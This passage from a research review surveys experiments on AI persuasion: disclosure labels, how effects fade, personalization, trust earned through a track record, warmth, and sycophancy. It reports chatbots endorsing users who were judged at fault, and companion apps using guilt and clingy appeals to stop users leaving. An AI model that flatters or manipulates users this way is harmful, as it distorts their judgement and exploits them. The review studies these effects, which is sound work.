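The longer disclosure combined several facts, so we can't tell whether people reacted to the chatbot's goal or to the fact that it had been told to hide it. The disclosure's effect might also wear off as people get used to such notices. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in the US election experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them. That might be another reason the shifts there were small.

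Disclosure worked less well in the bookshop. A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share of people who chose a promoted book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. This may be partly because a sponsored novel can be as enjoyable as any other, whereas people have reason to discount an argument about a policy once they know it is one-sided.

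Labels do matter in some other settings. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that warnings on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the claims in a post, presumably because a picture serves as evidence only if it is real. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research in which an AI label weakened health messages, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. Perceptions of the source can matter too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that, in conversations meant to correct economic misconceptions, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

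### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Participants might be giving the answers they think researchers want, but other evidence besides the lasting effects counts against this. People also gave away their own money and entered their email addresses on a campaign's website. In the conspiracy experiments, participants had as much reason to please the researchers with a post as with a belief rating, yet promotion significantly raised only belief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is also hard to explain this way, because their disclosure made the purpose of the conversation obvious and participants were persuaded less.

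The objection about paid attention is much stronger, because experiments in which everyone has agreed to talk can't show how many people would reply to a campaign at home. Results in the contest with experts were similar across nearly all the groups examined, but every participant had volunteered for online studies.

These experiments also involve strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so a friend might do better against an AI than a champion debater did. Familiarity might also make a chatbot with memory more persuasive.

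Text may also suit an AI that can write 300 words in a second. Speech would slow the AI down, while a human persuader might be helped by having a voice or face. The same researchers cite two studies that suggest the benefits of voice and video are modest. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In the other, high-quality, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. The listening result concerns humans, but it is another reason not to assume that attunement increases persuasion.

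The actions in these experiments took little time or money. A signature takes a minute, and the donations came from a £1 bonus that participants had just received. None of the experiments tested whether a chatbot could persuade someone to change jobs or stop taking a medicine. People would probably think harder about such decisions, but they also discuss them with assistants repeatedly and at length.

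### What fading implies for weekly conversations

Most of the political effect disappears without further persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants 5 to 10 months after the contest with experts, and 2,782 rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

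The effect of a conversation seems to fade more slowly over time. In the Levers experiments, roughly 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the election experiments about a third did. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would remain after five months. In the contest with experts, about 14% of the AI's effect remained by then, and even the low end of the estimate is about 3%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and policies, but it suggests that a small part of the change is fairly permanent.

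The AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect over time as the human persuaders did, although the human figure is too uncertain for a precise comparison. This also counts somewhat against the idea that AI persuades by overwhelming people. If long, rapid messages left people no time to think, then under the elaboration likelihood model the resulting opinions should fade unusually fast.

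Fading matters much less when a system talks to the same person every week. In the earlier example, a monthly conversation moved someone 10 points, and 40% of the shift remained by the next one. If the conversations were weekly and the shift faded at the same steady rate, about 80% would remain by the next one. If each new conversation only restores the original shift, the person stays between 8 and 10 points from where they started for as long as the conversations continue. If each conversation instead adds 10 points to what is left, the total shift levels off at about 50 points.

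The higher figure is implausible because most people would reach the end of the scale before changing that much. The lower figure is plausible and still important, because an effect that looks temporary in an experiment would become a continuing influence. Experiments with a single conversation can't show where the true figure lies between the two.

Even the standing influence would not require memory, because a chatbot permanently instructed to argue for a policy could make the same case every week to someone it had no record of. Memory would add to that influence if it made each conversation do more than restore the effect of the previous one.

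## Experiments on personalization and on trust in the assistant

Some of the single-conversation experiments also tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has information about the person. In every case the information came from a questionnaire, not from memories of real conversations, so the results show how much a few facts about a stranger add to a chatbot's influence.

### A debate against an informed opponent

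The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans held short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly chosen side, against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates against GPT-4 and half of those against another participant, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

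With this information, GPT-4 raised by 81.2% the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opposing side, compared with a human opponent without it. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) cites 820 participants and an increase of 81.7%, which probably come from an early version of the GPT-4 paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024).

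The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, so an 81% increase in the odds raises the share by less than 81%. Suppose half of the people who debate a human end up above a certain level of agreement with their opponent. The odds are then 1. An increase of 81.2% makes the odds 1.812 and the share 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%, which is 14 more people in every hundred. If only 20% of those who debate a human end up above that level, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.453 and the share rises to 31%, which is 11 more people in every hundred. The margin of error is wide. In the first case, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 72%.

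The 81.2% also combines two differences, because the informed GPT-4 was both an AI and better informed than the human it was compared with. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.9% relative to a human, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the information raised the odds by about 49%, which was only just significant (p = 0.04). If half of the people who debated the uninformed GPT-4 ended up above a certain level of agreement, about 60% of those who debated the informed GPT-4 would.

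Human debaters did not detectably benefit from the same information. They had only a few minutes to read it and work out how to use it, so the result may reflect the time limit more than a lack of skill.

The result is also hard to apply to ordinary conversations because participants had to defend a side. On average, their opinions moved towards that side in every condition except the debates with the informed GPT-4. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from keeping people from persuading themselves, which is less of an issue when someone asks an assistant for advice.

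### Smaller effects in other experiments

Four other studies compared the same AI with and without information about the participant. Three appeared earlier in this report: the Levers experiments, the election experiments, and Argyle and colleagues' study of persuasive messages. The fourth, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), recruited 266 Americans. Most of them debated one of 50 controversial topics with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, and the rest read a statement that opposed their view.

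| Study | What the model knew | What this added |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts, including political affiliation | About 49% higher odds of agreeing more with the AI |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The participant's opinion on the issue and reasons for it, plus nine demographic and political details in some versions | 0.43 percentage points |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, party and ideology | No detectable difference |
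| Lin and colleagues, in Poland | Information about the voter | No detectable difference in vote choice |
| Jiang and colleagues | Demographics, a self-description, personality traits, related opinions and a written argument on the topic | 0.06 points on a five-point scale, well within chance |

The Levers estimate is by far the most precise, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Personalization probably has a real benefit, but only about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues personalized the chatbot by adding information to its instructions, by training it on personalized conversations, and by training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. None of these methods added more than one point.

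Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on schools. The experiments could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have missed a benefit as small as the one in the Levers experiments. The researchers also summarized the main argument of every message and found that the tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made much the same arguments, so the profiles can hardly have helped the model choose better ones.

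The Polish experiment is less informative. A chatbot arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 9.5 points, compared with one arguing for his rival, Karol Nawrocki, and removing the personalization made no significant difference. But the 9.5-point estimate was uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points. The one sign that personalization helped came from Trzaskowski's existing supporters. The personalized chatbot made them 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote, and this effect was 5.2 points weaker without personalization. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such increase even with the personalized chatbot. Lin and colleagues tested many such combinations, so this result needs repeating.

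Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified changes in both the humans' and the chatbot's opinions, but their figures don't support this for the humans. People's ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalized one. Individuals varied so much that chance alone would often produce a gap three times as large. These averages count changes in either direction, and ratings changed by 0.75 points even among people who only read the statement. Some of the change in every group probably came from people answering slightly differently the second time.

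The chatbot's ratings shifted more than the participants' did. Jiang and colleagues told the chatbot to argue against each participant and asked for its own rating afterwards. But its rating had shifted towards the participant's, by 1.2 points in the standard version and 1.5 in the personalized one, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the results disagree

Richer information doesn't explain why personalization had a larger effect in the debates. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 only six facts about each person. The models in the Levers study had people's own reasons for their opinions, but this information increased their persuasiveness far less.

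Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. The 81.2% figure comes from comparing an AI that had personal information with a human who had none, whereas the small and null results come from comparing the same AI with and without such information. Even the fairer figure of 49% is hard to compare with the small and null results, because it is a change in odds rather than in average opinion.

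The choice of comparison matters in another way too. Like many older studies of matching, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* compares a good match with a bad one rather than with a generic message. It reports that people found AI-written political messages more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. For each standard deviation that participants were more liberal, they were willing to give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones.

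How firmly people hold their opinions might also matter, but the evidence is weak. In the debates, the informed GPT-4 had no significant advantage over a human on the ten topics people felt most strongly about. But there were only 50 debates of each kind on these topics, so the estimate ranged from a 15% fall in the odds to a 216% rise. In the Levers experiments, opinions were clearly open to change, yet personalization added almost nothing.

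Message length is a more promising explanation. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the informed and uninformed versions, and they suspect that the information changed which issues GPT-4 raised. A chatbot with room for twenty claims may well include the argument that suits a particular person without any information about them. An experiment could test this by varying message length and personalization independently.

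Chance may explain the rest. With 150 debates of each kind, only a large difference could reach statistical significance, so a significant result from a study of this size is likely to overstate the true effect. The Levers estimate deserves more weight for political conversations with a chatbot whose replies have no length limit.

### A questionnaire and months of conversation

The Levers models had each participant's opinion on the exact issue, in that person's own words, from a few minutes earlier. An assistant with memory usually has less information about a user's view of a specific issue. After months of helping someone with recipes and spreadsheets, it may have nothing relevant to a new policy on rail fares. Memory might therefore add even less to a political argument than a good questionnaire would.

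Personal decisions are different because Daniel's age, education and party would be little help in predicting whether he will accept a job offer. Months of conversation might reveal how much he has saved, what he is afraid of and how he responded to earlier advice. A demographic form would not include the goals and preferences that ChatGPT tends to save.

Several researchers expect other information to matter more. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress that their null result concerned one model, one way of instructing it, and only demographic facts, and suggest that it may be a lower limit on what AI can gain from personalization. Salvi and colleagues expect larger effects from personality traits and moral values. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some hard-to-obtain fact might make personalization effective, or that background information helps mainly between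 humans, because it creates a bond.

These suggestions are plausible but mostly untested, and the evidence so far should lower our expectations somewhat. Jiang and colleagues did include two personality measures, but their sample was too small to reveal a modest benefit. The null results make it unlikely that demographics and stated opinions provide a large benefit in a single political conversation, but they don't show how much real memories would influence a decision like Daniel's.

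### When a good record makes an assistant more persuasive

Repeated use gives people experience with an assistant, apart from anything the assistant remembers about them. In four experiments published in November 2026, Jones and colleagues tested whether people become easier to persuade once an assistant has helped them.

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They got about half right. They then discussed five questions with an AI advisor for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

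In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the final question was one the participant felt unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion much harder. The advisor argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The table shows how often the final conversation persuaded participants to switch answers.

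| Final question | Feedback | Advisor previously always right | Advisor previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct (third experiment) | No | 38% | 48% |

A good record made the advisor more persuasive when people received feedback, but without feedback the differences were not statistically significant. The effect held even when the advisor was later wrong. In the first experiment, the advisor promoted a false answer in half of the final conversations, and when an advisor with a perfect record did this, it succeeded 96% of the time. In the third experiment, people who had seen the advisor proved right four times gave up a correct answer two-thirds of the time.

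Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it rather than gain more. In their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and always gave feedback, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 90% after four correct answers, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison may understate the gain because the AI was right more often in the first conversations than in the last. When the researchers compared conversations in which it was right equally often, the rate rose from 74% to 90%, which was just statistically significant.

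The third experiment also suggests that trust can grow when it isn't already high. Among participants who had been confident and correct, an always-right advisor persuaded 67% of those who received feedback but only 38% of those who didn't. The advisor's confirmed record evidently mattered. Feedback also taught people that half of their own confident answers had been wrong, which might have made them more willing to switch, but people with the always-wrong advisor learned this too and switched much less.

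This effect doesn't seem to require a relationship. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the advisor's answer. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but with feedback they persuaded 25% of people after four right answers and 6% after four wrong ones. People may simply have learned that this source tended to be right. Human advisors in the fourth experiment gained almost nothing from a good record. They persuaded 51% of people, compared with 45% for advisors who had been right half the time. This might be because they often explained even correct answers badly.

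The AI could refer back to earlier conversations in all of these experiments because the researchers kept all five in one context window. They did not compare this AI with one that had no access to the earlier conversations, so we can't tell whether memory helped build trust.

### Everyday advice seldom comes with feedback

Some everyday uses provide quick feedback, such as whether a spreadsheet formula works. But if Daniel takes the new job and dislikes it, he won't find out whether staying would have been worse. Results can take years to appear, as with a pension, and may depend on many things besides the advice. Jones and colleagues point out that historical, political and personal questions may never get a definite answer. Their results suggest that bad advice in these areas may do little to reduce an assistant's influence.

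People sometimes noticed when the AI advisor was wrong. In the third experiment, when participants without feedback initially disagreed with the advisor in early conversations, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But those who had rejected false answers were no more sceptical of the advisor later. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

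Knowing that an advisor was unreliable did not always stop people from following it either. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet it still persuaded 61% of them in the final conversation. They were also about as likely to think its errors were honest mistakes as to think it had been instructed to mislead them. Someone who suspects deception would have more reason to stop using the assistant than someone who suspects a mistake, who might instead check the next answer.

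People's own knowledge gives them only limited protection against false answers. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers were about 17 points more persuasive than false ones among people who were 90% confident, but only about 1 point more among those who were 50% confident. People usually consult an assistant when they are unsure. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who considered themselves experts in a subject were not.

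Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians discuss the same social issue with an AI once a week for four weeks and found the opposite: people who enjoyed effortful thinking reported changing their opinions more. So did people who trusted AI more. The two studies measured different things, since an answer to a physics question is right or wrong, while changing one's view of climate policy may be a sign of careful thought. Carrillo and colleagues didn't vary trust, so their result can't show that trust caused people to change their opinions.

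The persuasion rates in the experiments by Jones and colleagues are probably higher than in most real situations. The advisor always disagreed in the final conversation, and participants had little reason to care about the answers and were not paid for correct ones. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more likely to hold elsewhere, because both groups faced these same circumstances. The experiments did not test whether trust earned on one kind of task carries over to another, as when the user in the earlier example follows pension advice because a spreadsheet fix worked.

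### Why people may argue less with an AI

People's beliefs about AI can affect how much it influences them, even before it has a track record. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

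Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less open to persuasion than people. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Someone who doesn't argue back also misses the chance to think of reasons to keep their own view.

The debate experiment offers some support. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with it. Salvi and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. People may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have taken unusually good arguments as a sign that a machine wrote them.

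Other evidence suggests that the effect is not general. In the study of doubtful beliefs that Dolan describes, people who thought they were talking to an expert changed their minds as much as those who knew it was an AI. People may also see little point in arguing with an expert, so this doesn't directly contradict Tomaino. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, about half of the participants with human advisors mistook them for AI, and these participants were no easier to persuade than the rest. The questions in that experiment were factual, though, and people may care more about defending a preference than a guess about physics.

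The belief that AI can't be persuaded is often wrong. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o moved further towards its human opponents' positions than they moved towards its own. Models differ, however. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI gave up a false position in 11% of the conversations with people who disagreed with it, but the newer GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. Memory could make an assistant's changes of position more visible, for example if it recalled that a user had corrected it in an earlier conversation. If Tomaino is right, people would then argue with it more, and it would become less persuasive.

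## Experiments on warmth, flattery and voice

Emotional attunement combines several behaviours that experiments can separate. For example, an experiment can vary how friendly an assistant is independently of how often it agrees with users. None of the experiments in this section tested memory across conversations, so they show the effects of warmth and flattery only when an assistant has no history with the user.

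### Praise and emojis in a budget decision

In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 UK adults read about an invented city with worsening floods. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood-barrier system, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4 and instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

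Every version of the assistant used the same counterarguments. The warm versions also praised the participant's questions and added emojis, and the contextualized versions explained the arguments in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not contextualized | 11.5 points | 60% |
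| Neutral, contextualized | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not contextualized | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm and contextualized | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced confidence most. Adding either warmth or contextualization alone cut this effect by more than half, but the version with both was not significantly less persuasive than the plain one. This is possibly because people judge a chatbot against their expectations, and references to someone's hobbies may suit a chatty assistant but seem odd from a neutral one. That would explain why contextualization made only the neutral version less persuasive, but not why warmth alone also reduced persuasion.

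This pattern needs to be replicated, because the differences were below 8 points and the experiment, with about 100 people per version, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 10. A safer conclusion is that praise and emojis don't help much. Averaged over both kinds of explanation, warmth reduced the assistant's effect by 1.9 points, with a plausible range from a 6.5-point reduction to a 2.8-point increase.

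Neither cue detectably changed people's decisions. After the conversation, 57% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it. There was no control group that reconsidered the budget without talking to the assistant, but random changes of mind would be unlikely to be so one-sided, so the assistant evidently influenced many decisions without relying on warmth. However, participants had nothing at stake and had never heard of the project, so they were probably easier to sway than people deciding about their own savings.

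The experiment is also a narrow test of warmth. It compared a fairly friendly assistant with a more effusive one, since participants rated the neutral answers 4.5 out of 7 for warmth and the warm ones 5.4. The praise came from three fixed greetings, such as "Great question", which the assistant used whatever the participant had asked. Someone who reads several in a row may well find them insincere. A flood budget also gives an assistant little reason to express sympathy. *Personalized to Persuade* recommends that future experiments test empathy and responsiveness instead.

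### Feeling comfortable and believing the assistant

The same experiment measured two kinds of trust. Emotional trust was how secure, comfortable and content people felt about relying on the assistant. Competent trust was whether they considered it unbiased, honest and a source with integrity. The name "competent trust" is slightly misleading, because none of the questions were about whether the assistant knew its subject.

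The two kinds of trust were related to persuasion in opposite directions. Confidence in the experts fell 3.5 points more for each additional point of competent trust, on a seven-point scale, and 2.9 points less for each additional point of emotional trust. If two people find the assistant equally honest, but one rates their comfort with it at 6 and the other at 3, the statistical model predicts that the more comfortable person's confidence in the experts will fall about 9 points less.

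This doesn't mean that making people comfortable protects them. Ratings of the assistant's honesty and of people's own comfort had a correlation of about 0.77, so the opposite signs depend on the minority whose two ratings were quite different. *Personalized to Persuade* suggests that people whose comfort exceeded their belief in the assistant may have seen it as nice but incompetent. People rated their trust only after deciding, so their decisions may also have affected their trust.

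Neither warmth nor contextualization significantly changed trust, so trust can't explain why these cues made the assistant less persuasive. Doubts about the assistant didn't reliably protect people from its influence either. People who reported knowing more about AI had less trust in the assistant's competence, yet they were more likely to follow it in their decision. Their self-ratings may partly reflect confidence rather than knowledge.

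### Flattering advice about quarrels

An assistant can go beyond a pleasant tone and endorse what a user did, for example by saying she was right to shout at her sister. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 models do this. They used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues drew on, all by writers whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

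They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that took one of these two approaches.

| Experiment | Difference in feeling "in the right" after endorsement | Difference in willingness to repair the relationship |
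|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | +2.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | +1.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.0 points | −0.5 points |

All ratings used seven-point scales, and repairing the relationship included apologizing or changing one's behaviour. The smaller effects for real quarrels make sense, since people have usually thought about their own conflicts for much longer than a few minutes. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

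People also preferred the model that took their side. They rated its replies as better, trusted its ability and integrity more, and were about 13% more willing to consult it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" although it had mostly repeated their own view. An assistant can therefore gain trust by agreeing with people, without any record of good advice.

The first experiment varied endorsement and tone independently. Half of the replies were warm and human-like, and the rest were neutral and machine-like. Endorsement changed how people judged their own behaviour, but tone made no significant difference, either on its own or in combination with endorsement. Endorsement raised trust in the model's integrity slightly less when the tone was warm, perhaps because friendliness on top of agreement looked like an attempt to please.

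Whether people thought a person or an AI had written a reply also made little difference to how much it influenced their judgements, though they rated the same reply more highly when they thought a person had written it.

These experiments can't show how much flattery changed people's minds compared with getting no advice. Suppose everyone starts with a rating of 4, and one group ends at 4.5 after endorsement while the other ends at 3.5 after criticism. The groups differ by a full point, but flattery caused only half of that difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval.

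In the live conversations, no outsider had judged who was at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case criticism was the worse advice and their reluctance to apologize was reasonable. The imagined conflicts give clearer evidence of harm because outsiders had already judged that the person participants played was at fault.

This kind of flattery strengthens a user's existing view rather than steering them towards someone else's. Some models endorse users more often when they have a profile of them, so memory could increase flattery's influence by exposing people to more flattering advice, even if each reply has the same effect as before.

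### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

Tone may matter indirectly, by changing what a model says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation.

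On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the paper's averages for the four tests range from 4.9 to 8.6. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a false belief. In one illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

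Extra training can damage a model whatever style it teaches. To check whether this explained the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, which suggests that the warm style caused the errors. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, caused smaller and less consistent losses.

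A later experiment casts doubt on this explanation. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained one version of each model on warm replies and another on ChatGPT's original replies. Accuracy on the trivia, misconception and medical questions fell by about 6 points on average with both versions, so on these tests the decline came from training on the conversations, regardless of tone.

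Both findings could be right. The original replies came from an older ChatGPT, and learning to imitate them may have made newer models worse regardless of tone. The two experiments also used models of different sizes. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the cold style only on larger models, and any extra training may harm small models more. An experiment that trained large and small models on original, cold and warm replies could test both explanations.

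The later experiment does little to weaken the finding about false beliefs, which matters more for influence than a few missed trivia questions. Shi and colleagues did test sycophancy, but their models gave the sycophantic answer 94% to 96% of the time before any extra training, which left almost no room to detect an increase from warmth.

Some of their other results suggest that indiscriminate warmth does have drawbacks. They trained the same small models on a dataset closer to the test questions, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each subject. In all three cases, the model trained on the warm tone scored lower on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. In a preliminary experiment with one small model, rewarding empathy directly also weakened honesty and factual recall.

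Warmth doesn't have to make a model less accurate, though. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm about everything, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. It scored best when they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts.

Emotional messages also don't always make models less reliable. When the same researchers added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions, the models became more honest under pressure. But the original Llama model's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering the question.

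No users took part in either study, but as we saw earlier, false claims persuade people about as well as true ones. A warm assistant could therefore mislead more people without being more persuasive, because more of what it tells them is wrong.

### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

Characters in companion apps sometimes express feelings of their own, especially when a user is about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbyes to characters in six popular apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user talking, from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did. The pressure appeared after only four exchanges, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

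The researchers then tested five of these appeals on 1,161 US adults. Participants chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of the appeals. They could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
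| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving without answering | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that Jessie exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five appeals kept people in the conversation longer than the polite farewell did. The most effective, "I want to say one more thing," was also the least emotional. It leaves the conversation unfinished, and most people would probably ask what the thing was. The openly needy plea kept people for the least time of any appeal.

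Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger partly explained the extra messages after all five appeals. Guilt and enjoyment did not help explain either effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. A companion app that counted these messages as engagement would therefore include many from people who were trying to leave.

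In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the appeals also made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticize it to others. Coercive and needy language had the worst effects. A later summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* adds that curiosity was less likely to make people stay when they perceived an intent to manipulate them.

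Participants had known Jessie for a quarter of an hour, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on an existing bond. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might therefore respond very differently to being told that it needs them. An app with memory could also make the plea more personal, for example by mentioning a worry the user had shared the week before. The experiment shows that strangers will stay for an extra minute or so, but it provides little evidence about whether a companion could change their beliefs.

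### Voice and faces

All of these experiments used text. A voice could convey concern without adding words, so it might avoid the distraction that emojis and praise may cause. Ignoring a plea to stay might also feel ruder if it came from a face on a screen.

But speech would also slow an assistant down. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI typically wrote 294 words per message. Saying that many would take nearly two minutes at about 150 words a minute, and a listener can't skim ahead. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims quickly, the slower pace could reduce its persuasiveness more than the warmth of a voice increases it.

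A fair test would deliver the same words as text, in a flat voice and in an expressive voice. Both voices would need to speak at the same speed, so that any difference in their effects came from the expression. Adding an avatar to half of each voice group would show whether a face has any further effect. The next section describes a four-week trial that compares voice with text over repeated use. This is closer to how people use companions, but it makes it harder to isolate persuasion in any one conversation.

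### How far friendliness helps persuasion

There is some evidence that rapport can aid persuasion. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. In three of the four versions, a second chatbot called Yuu joined as another listener to be persuaded. People changed their attitudes most when Yuu first made friendly small talk with them and then came to agree with the persuader. Their attitudes changed less when Yuu made small talk but stayed unconvinced.

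In this experiment, though, the friendly chatbot didn't make the arguments. The result suggests that people may follow the example of a companion they have warmed to, which is different from finding a warm persuader more convincing. The experiment also didn't include a version in which Yuu stayed unconvinced and there was no small talk, so it can't show whether friendliness also makes a sceptical companion more influential.

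Earlier research cited in *Personalized to Persuade* is also mixed. In one study, warmth made people more willing to accept an AI's answers mainly when they were uncertain. In another, people agreed more with AI advice in two of three tasks when the explanations matched their own criteria for the decision. But people relied less on models that imitated the way their social group spoke. An assistant that addresses what matters to a user may thus influence them more than one that only sounds familiar.

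The claim that emotional attunement makes AI more persuasive is therefore too broad. A friendlier style has added little persuasive effect when the arguments stay the same, at least in text and between strangers. Agreeing with users has a much clearer effect, but it mainly strengthens what they already think. Emotional appeals can also prompt action, as in the petition experiment, although concrete plans and pledges worked better there.

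Attunement in the fuller sense would mean noticing how a particular person feels and responding to it. To test whether this makes an assistant more persuasive, a study could have one assistant respond to each user's actual mood and another offer equally kind remarks chosen at random. Both would then argue for the same claim, one the user didn't already believe. If the first assistant persuaded more users, the advantage would come from reading their moods correctly, and memory might increase it by giving the assistant more information about each user.

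## Trials lasting weeks: attachment, trust and belief

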